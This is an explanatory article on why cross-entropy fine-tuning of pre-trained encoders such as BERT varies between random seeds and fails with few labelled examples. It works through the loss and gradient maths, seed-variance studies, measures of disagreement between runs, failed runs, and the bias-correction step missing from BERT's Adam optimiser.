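# Why cross-entropy fine-tuning of pre-trained language models is unstable and generalises poorly with few labelled examples

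## Fine-tuning a language model with cross-entropy

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Since about 2018, researchers have usually built text classifiers in two stages. They first pre-train a large neural network on unlabelled text, often by hiding words and having the network predict them. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on texts that people have labelled with the right class. Fine-tuning nearly always works by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, averaged over the examples.

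Fine-tuning is fairly dependable with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but often not with a few hundred. Two runs with the same data and settings can perform very differently because they use different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and some runs never learn the task. Researchers disagree about the cause. A much-cited 2020 paper attributed this to the cross-entropy loss, while other work points to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), the length of training, the randomly initialised output layer or the lack of data. All of these are parts of one standard procedure, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how it works.

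### From a text to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that later work followed. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors of numbers. Researchers at Google pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by masking 15% of the word pieces and training the network to predict them. The larger of its two versions has 340 million weights.

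Turning the encoder into a classifier takes one new layer. A special marker goes in front of every text, and the encoder's output at that position, a vector of 1,024 numbers in the larger version, serves as a summary of the whole text. These numbers are the features, written h below. Tasks about pairs of sentences work the same way: both sentences go in, with a separator between them, and one vector comes out. On top sits the classification head, which holds one row of weights w_k for each class k. Multiplying the features by a row's weights and adding up gives that class's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

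z_k = w_k · h

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The head's classes are specific to the new task, so pre-training cannot supply its weights, and they start out random. For a two-class task on the larger BERT, the head has 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the model's total. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) followed the usual practice in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* and drew each head weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.

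Fine-tuning then changes every weight in the encoder and the head. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and three passes through the training set, which makes about 240 weight updates with 2,500 examples and 12 with 100. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies two sources of randomness, the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

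### The loss and its gradient

Write y for the labelled class of an example. Its loss is

ℓ = −log p_y = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y

with natural logarithms, and the training loss is the average of ℓ over the N training examples. To lower it, the optimiser needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. The derivation in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes one line and ends in a very simple expression:

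∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Here q_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

With two classes, the head's small starting weights make the initial logits small. If both logits are exactly 0, then p = 0.5 for each class and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693, which is why the loss curve of a two-class run usually starts near 0.7. If the first class is correct, the gradient is −0.5 on its logit and +0.5 on the other, so a step against the gradient raises the first logit and lowers the second. If training brings the logits to (2, 0), the correct class has p = e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, the loss is 0.127, and the gradient on the correct logit shrinks to −0.119.

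| Logits (correct class first) | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Gradient on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | 0.00005 | 10.000 | −1.000 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| (5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 |

With two classes, the loss depends only on g, the correct logit minus the other, and is given by ℓ = log(1 + exp(−g)). When g is very negative, the loss is close to −g, so it grows without limit in proportion to how wrong the model is. When g is large and positive, the loss is close to exp(−g), which becomes tiny but would reach zero only with an infinite logit.

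Once the model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights in the head doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Training can therefore keep increasing the weights long after there are no training errors left to correct. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) connects this growth to overconfidence on new data in an image classifier. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) had already warned that a model that gives full probability to every training label may not generalise, and that large gaps combined with a bounded gradient make the model slow to adapt. It proposed label smoothing, which moves a small share of the label, 10% in the experiments, onto all classes equally. In the two-class example the target becomes (0.95, 0.05), and the loss is then lowest at a finite gap of ln 19, about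 2.9. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing consistently lowered the error rate, but only by about 0.2 percentage points.

The same algebra gives the gradient on the feature vector h, which is passed back to the encoder. For two classes it is −(1 − p_y)(w_y − w_other). At the first update, w_y and w_other are the random rows of the new head, so the first corrections to the 340 million pre-trained weights are computed from a gradient along a random direction. Experiments are needed to show whether this does lasting damage.

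### Why this loss is the default

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, noted that cross-entropy is the default classification loss in the main software packages for text, speech and images, and the only one that the popular textbooks discuss for neural networks. They knew of few experiments that justified this dominance. Cross-entropy does have a respectable history in statistics, though.

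One argument for cross-entropy is maximum likelihood. If the labels are independent, the probability the model gives to the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities p_y, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the individual losses. The weights with the lowest cross-entropy are therefore the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

The other argument concerns calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives probability 0.7 for a class, about 70% belong to that class. If 70% of readers would call an ambiguous review positive, a model that gives "positive" probability p has an expected cross-entropy loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7 and 0.765 at p = 0.9, and it is lowest when p equals the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Minimising cross-entropy therefore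 tends to give calibrated probabilities in classical logistic regression, where the model has few weights and plenty of data.

Few-shot fine-tuning is very different from that setting. Hui and Belkin doubted that the classical analysis carries over to large non-linear networks. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) treats the general belief as folklore, because even when a family of models contains perfectly calibrated members, the member with the lowest loss may be far from calibrated. A simpler problem with a hundred labels is that the ambiguous review appears once, with one label, so the 70% appears nowhere in the training data. The training loss keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1.

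### The tasks, and how few is few

Most of the evidence comes from GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Six of the tasks recur in the fine-tuning literature.

| Task | Question | Texts | Training examples | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | news, Wikipedia | 2,500 | 2 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | news | 3,700 | 2 |
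| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | linguistics books and articles | 8,500 | 2 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | film reviews | 67,000 | 2 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia | 105,000 | 2 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | ten sources, from fiction to government reports | 393,000 | 3 |

In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "same" reaches 68% accuracy. Instead of accuracy, CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and gives uninformed guessing a score of 0. The organisers kept some of the test labels private, so studies that need hundreds of runs often report scores on the validation set. RTE's validation set has 277 examples, so each one changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

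Papers differ on how many examples count as "few". Zhang and colleagues call a dataset small when it has under 10,000 training examples, which covers RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and they also cut eight GLUE datasets down to 1,000 examples each. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (Gunel, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses 20, 100 and 1,000 examples. Here "few-shot" means roughly 20 to 1,000 labelled training examples in total, and "small dataset" means anything under 10,000. A finding on all of CoLA may not hold at 20 examples, where training makes only a handful of updates unless it is run for longer.

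Even the few-shot experiments used more labels than their training-set sizes suggest. Gunel and colleagues chose their settings and best models on a validation set of about 500 labelled examples, 25 times the size of their smallest training set. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter setup in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, with 16 training and 16 validation examples per class.

Few-label classification in 2026 is mostly done by prompting a large model with no training, fine-tuning a large open model with LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the pre-trained weights fixed), or fine-tuning a small encoder as described above. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared the three on 13 test configurations, giving each the same 500 training labels plus a validation set. It measured how much each approach closed the gap between a bare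 prompt and the best method of the original paper. The median was 97% for LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, 72% for a commercial model with automatically improved prompts, and 59% for a fine-tuned encoder.

Small encoders are no longer the most accurate choice, but they are still cheap to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, with much lower delay and cost. Fine-tuning larger models is also unstable across random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports wide differences between five seeds for large language models fine-tuned on GLUE and SuperGLUE. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2 trained with 40% of its labels flipped lost no accuracy under one seed and collapsed entirely under another.

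Generalisation from very few labels is also poor. Uddin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 variant of BERT, on 32 film-review sentences from SST-2 and got an average accuracy of 77.2%. They got 92.4% when they kept the same encoder unchanged, used a set of prompts to obtain its outputs, and calculated the classifier directly from the labels. The encoder already contained most of the necessary information, but ordinary fine-tuning failed to use it.

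### The charge against the loss

Gunel and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook AI summarised the criticisms of cross-entropy. They wrote that it generalises poorly because it leaves poor margins, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. They also wrote that it copes badly with label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy, they added, tends to be unstable from run to run, especially when labels are scarce. They proposed adding a second loss that pulls examples of the same class together.

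The formulas make some of this plausible. Since the loss can fall through larger weights alone, a low training loss does not prove that the boundary is far from the data. A wrong label on an otherwise easy example has a loss of 10 and a gradient close to its maximum (top row of the table of logits), while thousands of correct examples contribute almost nothing. But the evidence behind the list is uneven. For margins, wrong labels and adversarial examples, Gunel and colleagues cited papers from 2015 to 2019 on classifiers in general, not on fine-tuned language models.

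Gunel and colleagues cited Dodge and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuning with cross-entropy is unstable, but neither group varied the loss, so their results don't show that cross-entropy is the cause. The randomness comes from the head's initial weights and the order of the data, not from the loss. Dodge and colleagues changed only the random seeds. Zhang and colleagues traced the instability to a missing correction step in the optimiser, upper encoder layers that make a bad starting point, and training that stops too soon. Devlin and colleagues had already found in 2018 that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They did not look for a cause, but restarted the training several times and kept the run that scored best on the validation set.

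## How much results vary between runs

In 2018, BERT's developers restarted bad fine-tuning runs and kept the best one. This gave them a usable model but did not show how much results vary between runs. Dodge and colleagues measured that variation two years later by fine-tuning the same model 2,100 times.

### One model, 2,100 runs

Dodge et al. (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on four GLUE tasks, changing only two random seeds between runs on each task. One seed set the starting weights of the classification head, and the other set the order of the training examples. For MRPC, RTE and CoLA, they used 25 seeds of each kind and ran all 625 combinations. For SST-2, a far bigger dataset, they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. Every run made three passes through the training data with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

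The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, which measures how far a typical run is from the average. The last two columns give the standard deviation when one seed stays the same and only the other changes. The score is accuracy for every task except CoLA, which uses Matthews correlation, and MRPC, which uses the average of accuracy and F1 (a score that balances missed positives against false alarms).

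| Task | Always guessing the commonest class | Standard deviation, all runs | Same head, new order | Same order, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 0.53 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 0.00 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST-2 | 0.51 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

On RTE, 0.069 is about 19 of the 277 validation examples. On SST-2 the spread is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

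On the three smaller tasks, part of the spread comes from failed runs, which end up no better than always guessing the most common class. The scores on MRPC and RTE form two clusters, one for the runs that learned the task and one for those that did not. A single standard deviation combines the gap between these clusters with the variation within them. If a tenth of RTE runs scored 0.53 and the rest all scored 0.72, the standard deviation would be 0.057 even though the successful runs did not vary.

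The seeds for the head's starting weights and the data order contributed about equally to the spread, which is surprising given how small a part of the model the head is. Fixing either one barely reduces the spread, and on the three small tasks neither by itself accounts for more than about a fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Most of the variance depends on the particular combination of the two, so a head that did well with one data order can fail with another.

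Even so, Dodge and colleagues found that some seeds do better on average. The best and worst seeds of each kind differed significantly at the 5% level on every task, giving eight significant differences in all. The test overstates their significance, because the researchers picked the best and worst after seeing the scores, and the extremes of 25 seeds will look different by chance alone. After a strict correction for the number of possible pairs, only the differences for head seeds on MRPC and order seeds on SST-2 remain significant. Luck is a less convincing explanation for head seed 12, which came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. If the rankings were random, the chance of at least one seed finishing in the top three on all four tasks would be about 1 in 200.

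### The expected best of x runs

When scores vary this much, the best of several runs will beat a typical one. Dodge and colleagues plotted the score that a researcher should expect from the best of x runs, for increasing values of x. Sort n observed scores from the lowest, v_1, to the highest, v_n. The expected best of x random draws from them is

E[best of x] = Σ_i v_i · [(i/n)^x − ((i−1)/n)^x]

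where the bracket is the probability that the highest of the x draws is v_i.

Suppose five runs on RTE score 0.53, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.76 (invented numbers). If we draw runs at random from these scores with replacement, a single run averages 0.678, the best of three averages 0.733 and the best of five averages 0.745. Comparing the best of five runs of a new method with a single run of an old one would show an average gain of nearly 7 percentage points, even if the two methods were identical.

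The real curves kept rising up to the largest number of runs. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, while two earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. On MRPC the best run scored 91.4, above the published results of XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three newer models with better pre-training. These gains came only from trying more runs. The best scores are somewhat inflated, because the same validation examples were used to choose the best run and to score it.

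The curve also has a practical use, because poor runs can often be recognised early. The best plan Dodge and colleagues found for using the computing time of 20 full runs on MRPC was to start 41 runs and, after 30% of training, continue only the 11 most promising.

### Where the randomness comes from

Results vary with dropout and the choice of labelled examples, as well as with head weights and data order. Dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero at every update. Dodge and colleagues used a dropout rate of 10% but did not measure its effect separately. They kept the labelled examples fixed by using the same training set for every run on a task.

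Runs with the same seed can still give different results because, by default, GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the small language model phi-1.5 had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured several sources of variation separately, using 1,000 labelled examples, 200 of them for validation. They varied one source ten ways, kept everything else fixed, and took the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this for 100 random settings of everything else and averaged the standard deviations, for 1,000 runs per source. Dropout varied only as part of everything else. The table gives the averages in points of macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) for the smaller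 versions of BERT and RoBERTa. DBPedia is a topic-sorting task with 14 classes.

| Model and task | All sources | Which examples have labels | Split into training and test data | Head weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| BERT, CoLA | 1.47 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| BERT, MRPC | 2.93 | 2.17 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| BERT, DBPedia | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
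| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 3.22 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 2.16 | 1.72 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.65 |

On two-class tasks, any one source of randomness alone produces most of the total spread, much as in the 2,100 BERT runs. With more classes, head weights and data order matter less. Pecher and colleagues rank the sources by importance, calculated as the spread from one source minus the spread from all the others, with the difference divided by the total spread. This score averaged 0.52 for the split into training and test data and 0.34 for the choice of labelled examples. On two-class tasks, it averaged 0.25 for data order and 0.19 for head weights.

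The lead of the first two is probably somewhat inflated, because both also change which 1,000 texts make up the test set. A new test set alone can move the score of an 87%-accurate model by about a point.

These spreads of 1 to 3 points are much smaller than the 6 to 10 points in the 2020 experiment, even though Pecher and colleagues used fewer labels. They also used smaller models, tuned the training settings, halved the learning rate and trained for longer. The number of labels alone therefore does not determine the spread.

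### With 16 to 100 labels

The choice of examples should matter more as the training set shrinks. When texts are drawn at random from a pool that is half positive, the share of positive texts has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in draws of 20 and 1.6 points in draws of 1,000. Topics, lengths and wordings also vary more between small draws.

Several few-shot papers confirm this variation, though mostly for methods other than a standard classification head. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) tested PET, which fine-tunes a small model to fill in a blank in a prompt and so needs no randomly initialised classification head. On every task, swapping one set of 32 training examples for another could change the results substantially, although PET's average across tasks stayed close to that of the much larger GPT-3. The paper's training examples were published as FewGLUE so that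 others could compare methods on the same set.

*MEAL* (2022) treats variation between runs on the same examples and variation from the choice of examples as separate problems in prompt-based fine-tuning. Existing methods for reducing the variation between runs failed, but combining several runs into one classifier helped. Algorithms that choose which texts to label reduced the variation from the choice of examples.

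How much scores vary also depends on the dataset. In *Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification* (2022), scores across five random draws of one example per class were largely stable on Snips, a set of user requests, and more variable on ATIS, a similar set. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same.

With few labelled examples, a low spread between runs can mean that a model has learned very little. *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification* (2022) repeated each experiment on ten random draws of labelled claims. With ten shots or fewer, fine-tuned BERT varied less than a method that compares the meanings of claim and evidence, but BERT also performed worse. Above ten shots, BERT varied much more than the other method. A classifier that has learned almost nothing scores about the same whichever examples it is trained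 on, so the spread can grow when learning begins.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

The standard deviation of the score has a further weakness, which is that two runs can get the same number of test items right without getting the same items right. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, therefore compared it with six other measures. The simplest is pairwise disagreement, the share of test items on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs. For m runs and n test items it is

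D = 2 / (n·m·(m−1)) · Σ_{i<j} Σ_k [run i and run j answer item k differently]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match.

In a hypothetical two-class test with ten items, run A gets items 1 and 2 wrong, and run B gets items 3 and 4 wrong. Both score 80%, so the standard deviation of their accuracy is zero, but they disagree on four of the ten items. A third run, C, gets items 1 and 3 wrong and also scores 80%. It disagrees with A on two items and with B on two, so D, the average share of items on which two runs disagree, is (4 + 2 + 2) / 30, or about 0.27.

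Two runs with the same error rate e on a two-class task can disagree on anywhere from none of the items to a fraction 2e of them. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e).

Du and Nguyen fine-tuned the larger BERT and RoBERTa models on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, with ten seeds per method. With BERT on RTE, ordinary fine-tuning reached 71.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and two runs disagreed on 13.8% of the test items on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 41%, so the runs shared most of their mistakes.

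The standard deviation of 1.8 points is also much smaller than the 6.9 that Dodge and colleagues measured on RTE. The newer runs made five passes over the training data, raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and used an optimiser with bias correction (which adjusts for its running averages starting at zero). Both sets of runs minimised the cross-entropy loss, so the loss cannot explain the difference in standard deviation.

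Four proposed remedies for instability showed how far the measures can diverge. The figures below are for BERT on MRPC, in percentage points.

| Method | Standard deviation of F1 | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Mixout (randomly swaps in outputs from the pre-trained weights) | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Smaller learning rates in lower layers | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Fresh random weights in the top five layers | 0.8 | 7.1 |
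| Pulling weights back towards their pre-trained values | 1.2 | 8.7 |

Mixout is the most stable method by standard deviation but the second least stable by disagreement. Smaller learning rates in lower layers rank last for stability by standard deviation and second by disagreement. The standard deviations come from ten runs and about 200 test items, so a gap of 0.1 between two of them is weak evidence of a real difference. Re-initialising the top layers was the only remedy that beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure and every task.

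Of the other, finer measures, one compares the probabilities that two runs assign to each class, and three compare the encoder's internal vectors. Du and Nguyen checked whether these measures were valid, for example whether they separated successful runs from failed ones. One of the three vector measures did not pass. They also found that the measures agree most when runs are very unstable and agree less as training becomes steadier. They advise using more than one measure, especially when the first suggests little instability. These measurements do not cover new kinds of input, on which runs with equal test scores can also behave differently.

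### Seed studies of 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) describe *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* as a study of large language models, but they tested only the encoder RoBERTa-large. They trained it with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The spread was 0.16 points on QNLI but 18.2 points on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, where the average was 69.6%. With only five runs, a spread that wide almost certainly means that some ended near chance. The number of labels was a poor predictor of the spread. CB, with 250 training examples, had a spread of only 1.1 points, while the far larger MultiRC had 12.2.

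On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, accuracy varied by just 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average.

In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a RoBERTa baseline on about 9,300 pairs of arguments to predict which argument in each pair people find more convincing. Over ten seeds, its accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. A logistic regression on 55 hand-built features reached 0.775, well above RoBERTa's average, though a lucky RoBERTa run beats it. The team did not tune RoBERTa's settings, and tuning might well have reduced the spread. On another of their four datasets the standard deviation was only 0.022, but the average accuracy was 0.51, close to chance.

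Fine-tuning can also be unstable in much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, with 59,107 training examples. They spent weeks comparing training sets and recipes before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

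This setting differs greatly from few-shot classification because the model writes out its answers and has plenty of examples. Formatting partly explains the weak run, which omitted the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs.

Three runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. In *AQLoRA*, one method looked far less reproducible than another after three runs of each (p = 0.03), but a fourth run of each removed the difference.

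Large models sometimes vary little between runs. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.05 to 0.14 points across three runs per setting on MNLI and an image dataset.

If the standard deviation is known, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a real difference Δ between two methods:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

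Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford either number of runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also gives cost as the reason large models are rarely compared over several seeds.

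*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) covers 415 papers on randomness, of which 254 acknowledge the problem but do not study it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 simulation in which comparing one run of each method produced a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

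Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at classifying 29,095 prompts as safe or unsafe, using up to 15 seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher. On the encoder, this gap disappeared once they tuned the learning rates of both methods in the same way. Running more seeds can show whether two setups really differ, but not which part of the setup causes the difference.

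## Runs that never learn the task

Where results on small datasets vary most between runs, failed runs account for much of the variation. Two groups explained these failures independently in 2020. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined how the training loss behaved in failed runs and which layers stopped learning. Zhang and colleagues began with the optimiser. Both groups found that most failures disappeared once they restored a step that BERT's developers had left out of Adam, the usual optimiser. Both kept cross-entropy on every classification task, so the fix did not involve changing the loss.

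### Inside a failed run

Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with its standard settings, making three passes through the training data in batches of 16. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose from zero to 0.00002 over the first tenth of the updates (the warm-up), then fell steadily back to zero.

In ten failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed close to ln 2, the usual starting value for a two-class task, from the first update to the last. These runs had not fitted even their own training examples. That rules out overfitting as the cause, since an overfitted model has a low training loss and does badly only on new texts.

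The researchers then compared the size of the gradients in each layer between one failed and one successful run. In the successful run, the gradients were small for about the first 70 updates and then grew. By the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. The failed run's gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers but stayed large in the classification head and the layer just below it, so training kept changing the top of the network but had little effect on the lower layers. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later relatives of BERT, showed the same pattern.

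At a loss of ln 2, each example's gradient on the logits is still half its maximum, but the gradient shrank as it passed back through the network. Engineers normally prevent this by choosing starting weights that keep every layer's values on a standard scale, but here this would overwrite the pre-trained weights, which are the reason for using the model.

Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the loss on a plane through the pre-trained weights, the weights of a failed run and the weights of a successful run. The failed run lay in a valley with high loss and small gradients, separated from the successful run by a ridge. The maps for RTE, MRPC and CoLA looked similar. A two-dimensional slice through a space of 340 million dimensions can't show whether some path leads around the ridge, but the maps are consistent with the failed run getting stuck.

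### Forgetting and small datasets

Earlier papers had mostly offered two explanations for unstable fine-tuning. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. If fine-tuning erased what BERT had learned in pre-training, the model might have nothing useful left to build on.

Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE models and measured how well each could still predict masked words in Wikipedia text. They then restored the pre-trained weights layer by layer, starting from the top. The failed models had become much worse at predicting masked words, but restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had also lost some of this ability in their top layers, but far less.

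Six models is a small sample, but there is a stronger argument. Forgetting normally happens because the new task overwrites the old one, and the failed runs had not learned a new task. The gradients also explain why the damage was in the top layers, since only those layers were receiving sizeable updates. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failure to learn the task causes the forgetting.

The other explanation was too little data. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds on 1,000 training examples from each of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI. With the usual three passes, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as three passes through the full dataset would take. By my count, that is about 690 updates for MRPC and 19,600 for QNLI, compared with 190 for three passes through 1,000 examples. With the extra updates,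 the spread of results across seeds was almost the same as on the full datasets. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one failed on CoLA.

They repeated the test on SciTail, a set of about 23,600 science questions where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The most common class makes up 63% of the set.

| Training on SciTail | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
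| All examples, 3 passes | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 passes | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 passes | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Extra updates removed the instability but recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on a small dataset.

The comparison changes more than the number of updates. Warm-up takes a tenth of the run, so on QNLI it grew from about 19 updates to about 1,960. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run has a different learning-rate schedule, and this difference matters a great deal because of how Adam works.

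### The step missing from Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight in the network. If g_t is the gradient of a weight at update t, then

m_t = 0.9 · m_{t−1} + 0.1 · g_t

v_t = 0.999 · v_{t−1} + 0.001 · g_t²

Here m_t is an average of recent gradients and v_t is an average of their squares. Adam moves the weight by the learning rate times m_t / √v_t. Dividing by √v_t makes the step size roughly independent of the gradient's size.

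Both averages start at zero, so both are too small at first. Take the first update, with any gradient g. Then m is 0.1g and √v is √0.001 · g, or about 0.032g, and the ratio is 3.2 when it should be 1. Bias correction fixes this by dividing m_t by 1 − 0.9^t and v_t by 1 − 0.999^t before taking the ratio. Without it, every update is too large by the factor

r_t = (1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

| Update t | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
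|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor r_t | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The error grows before it shrinks because the two averages, m and v, approach their proper values at different speeds. With a constant gradient, m reaches about 65% of its proper value after 10 updates, while v takes about 1,000 updates to get that close. In between, Adam divides a nearly correct m by a √v that is much too small.

Warm-up protects a long run from large early updates, but in a short run it ends when the error is near its worst. The next table shows this for the settings of Zhang and colleagues, who used batches of 32, three passes, a warm-up over the first tenth of the updates and a planned peak learning rate of 0.00002. The effective peak is the planned peak multiplied by r_t at the end of warm-up.

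| Training set | Updates in total | Updates in warm-up | r_t at the end of warm-up | Effective peak rate | r_t at the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 96 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.00013 | 3.3 |
| RTE | 234 | 23 | 6.0 | 0.00012 | 2.2 |
| CoLA | 804 | 80 | 3.6 | 0.00007 | 1.3 |
| MNLI | 36,800 | 3,680 | 1.01 | 0.00002 | 1.0 |

A run on RTE therefore peaks at six times the intended learning rate and never falls to it. On MNLI, the error is largest in the first few dozen updates, when the learning rate is still close to zero. The extra updates that Mosbach and colleagues gave their 1,000-example runs had the same effect, because they extended the warm-up beyond the updates where the error is largest.

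Devlin and colleagues left Adam's bias correction out of BERT's training code in 2018, and several widely used software libraries copied their version. Many early studies of instability used this version, including the 2,100 runs of Dodge and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small datasets: RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B (which asks for a score of how similar two sentences are). Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored under 55%, on a test set where always giving the more common answer scores 52.5%. The correction reduced the spread of scores across seeds on all four datasets. In later experiments with the correction, 20 runs on RTE averaged 69.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The correction also lowered average training loss, which is consistent with the finding that failed runs underfit.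 On the full MNLI dataset it made almost no difference: test accuracy was 86.9% with it and 87.0% without.

The correction also reduces the need for restarts. Zhang and colleagues simulated running several seeds and keeping the one with the best validation score. With corrected Adam, 5 or 10 runs reliably produced a good model. With more runs, the expected test score began to fall, because the best score among many runs on a small validation set (139 examples for RTE) is partly due to luck.

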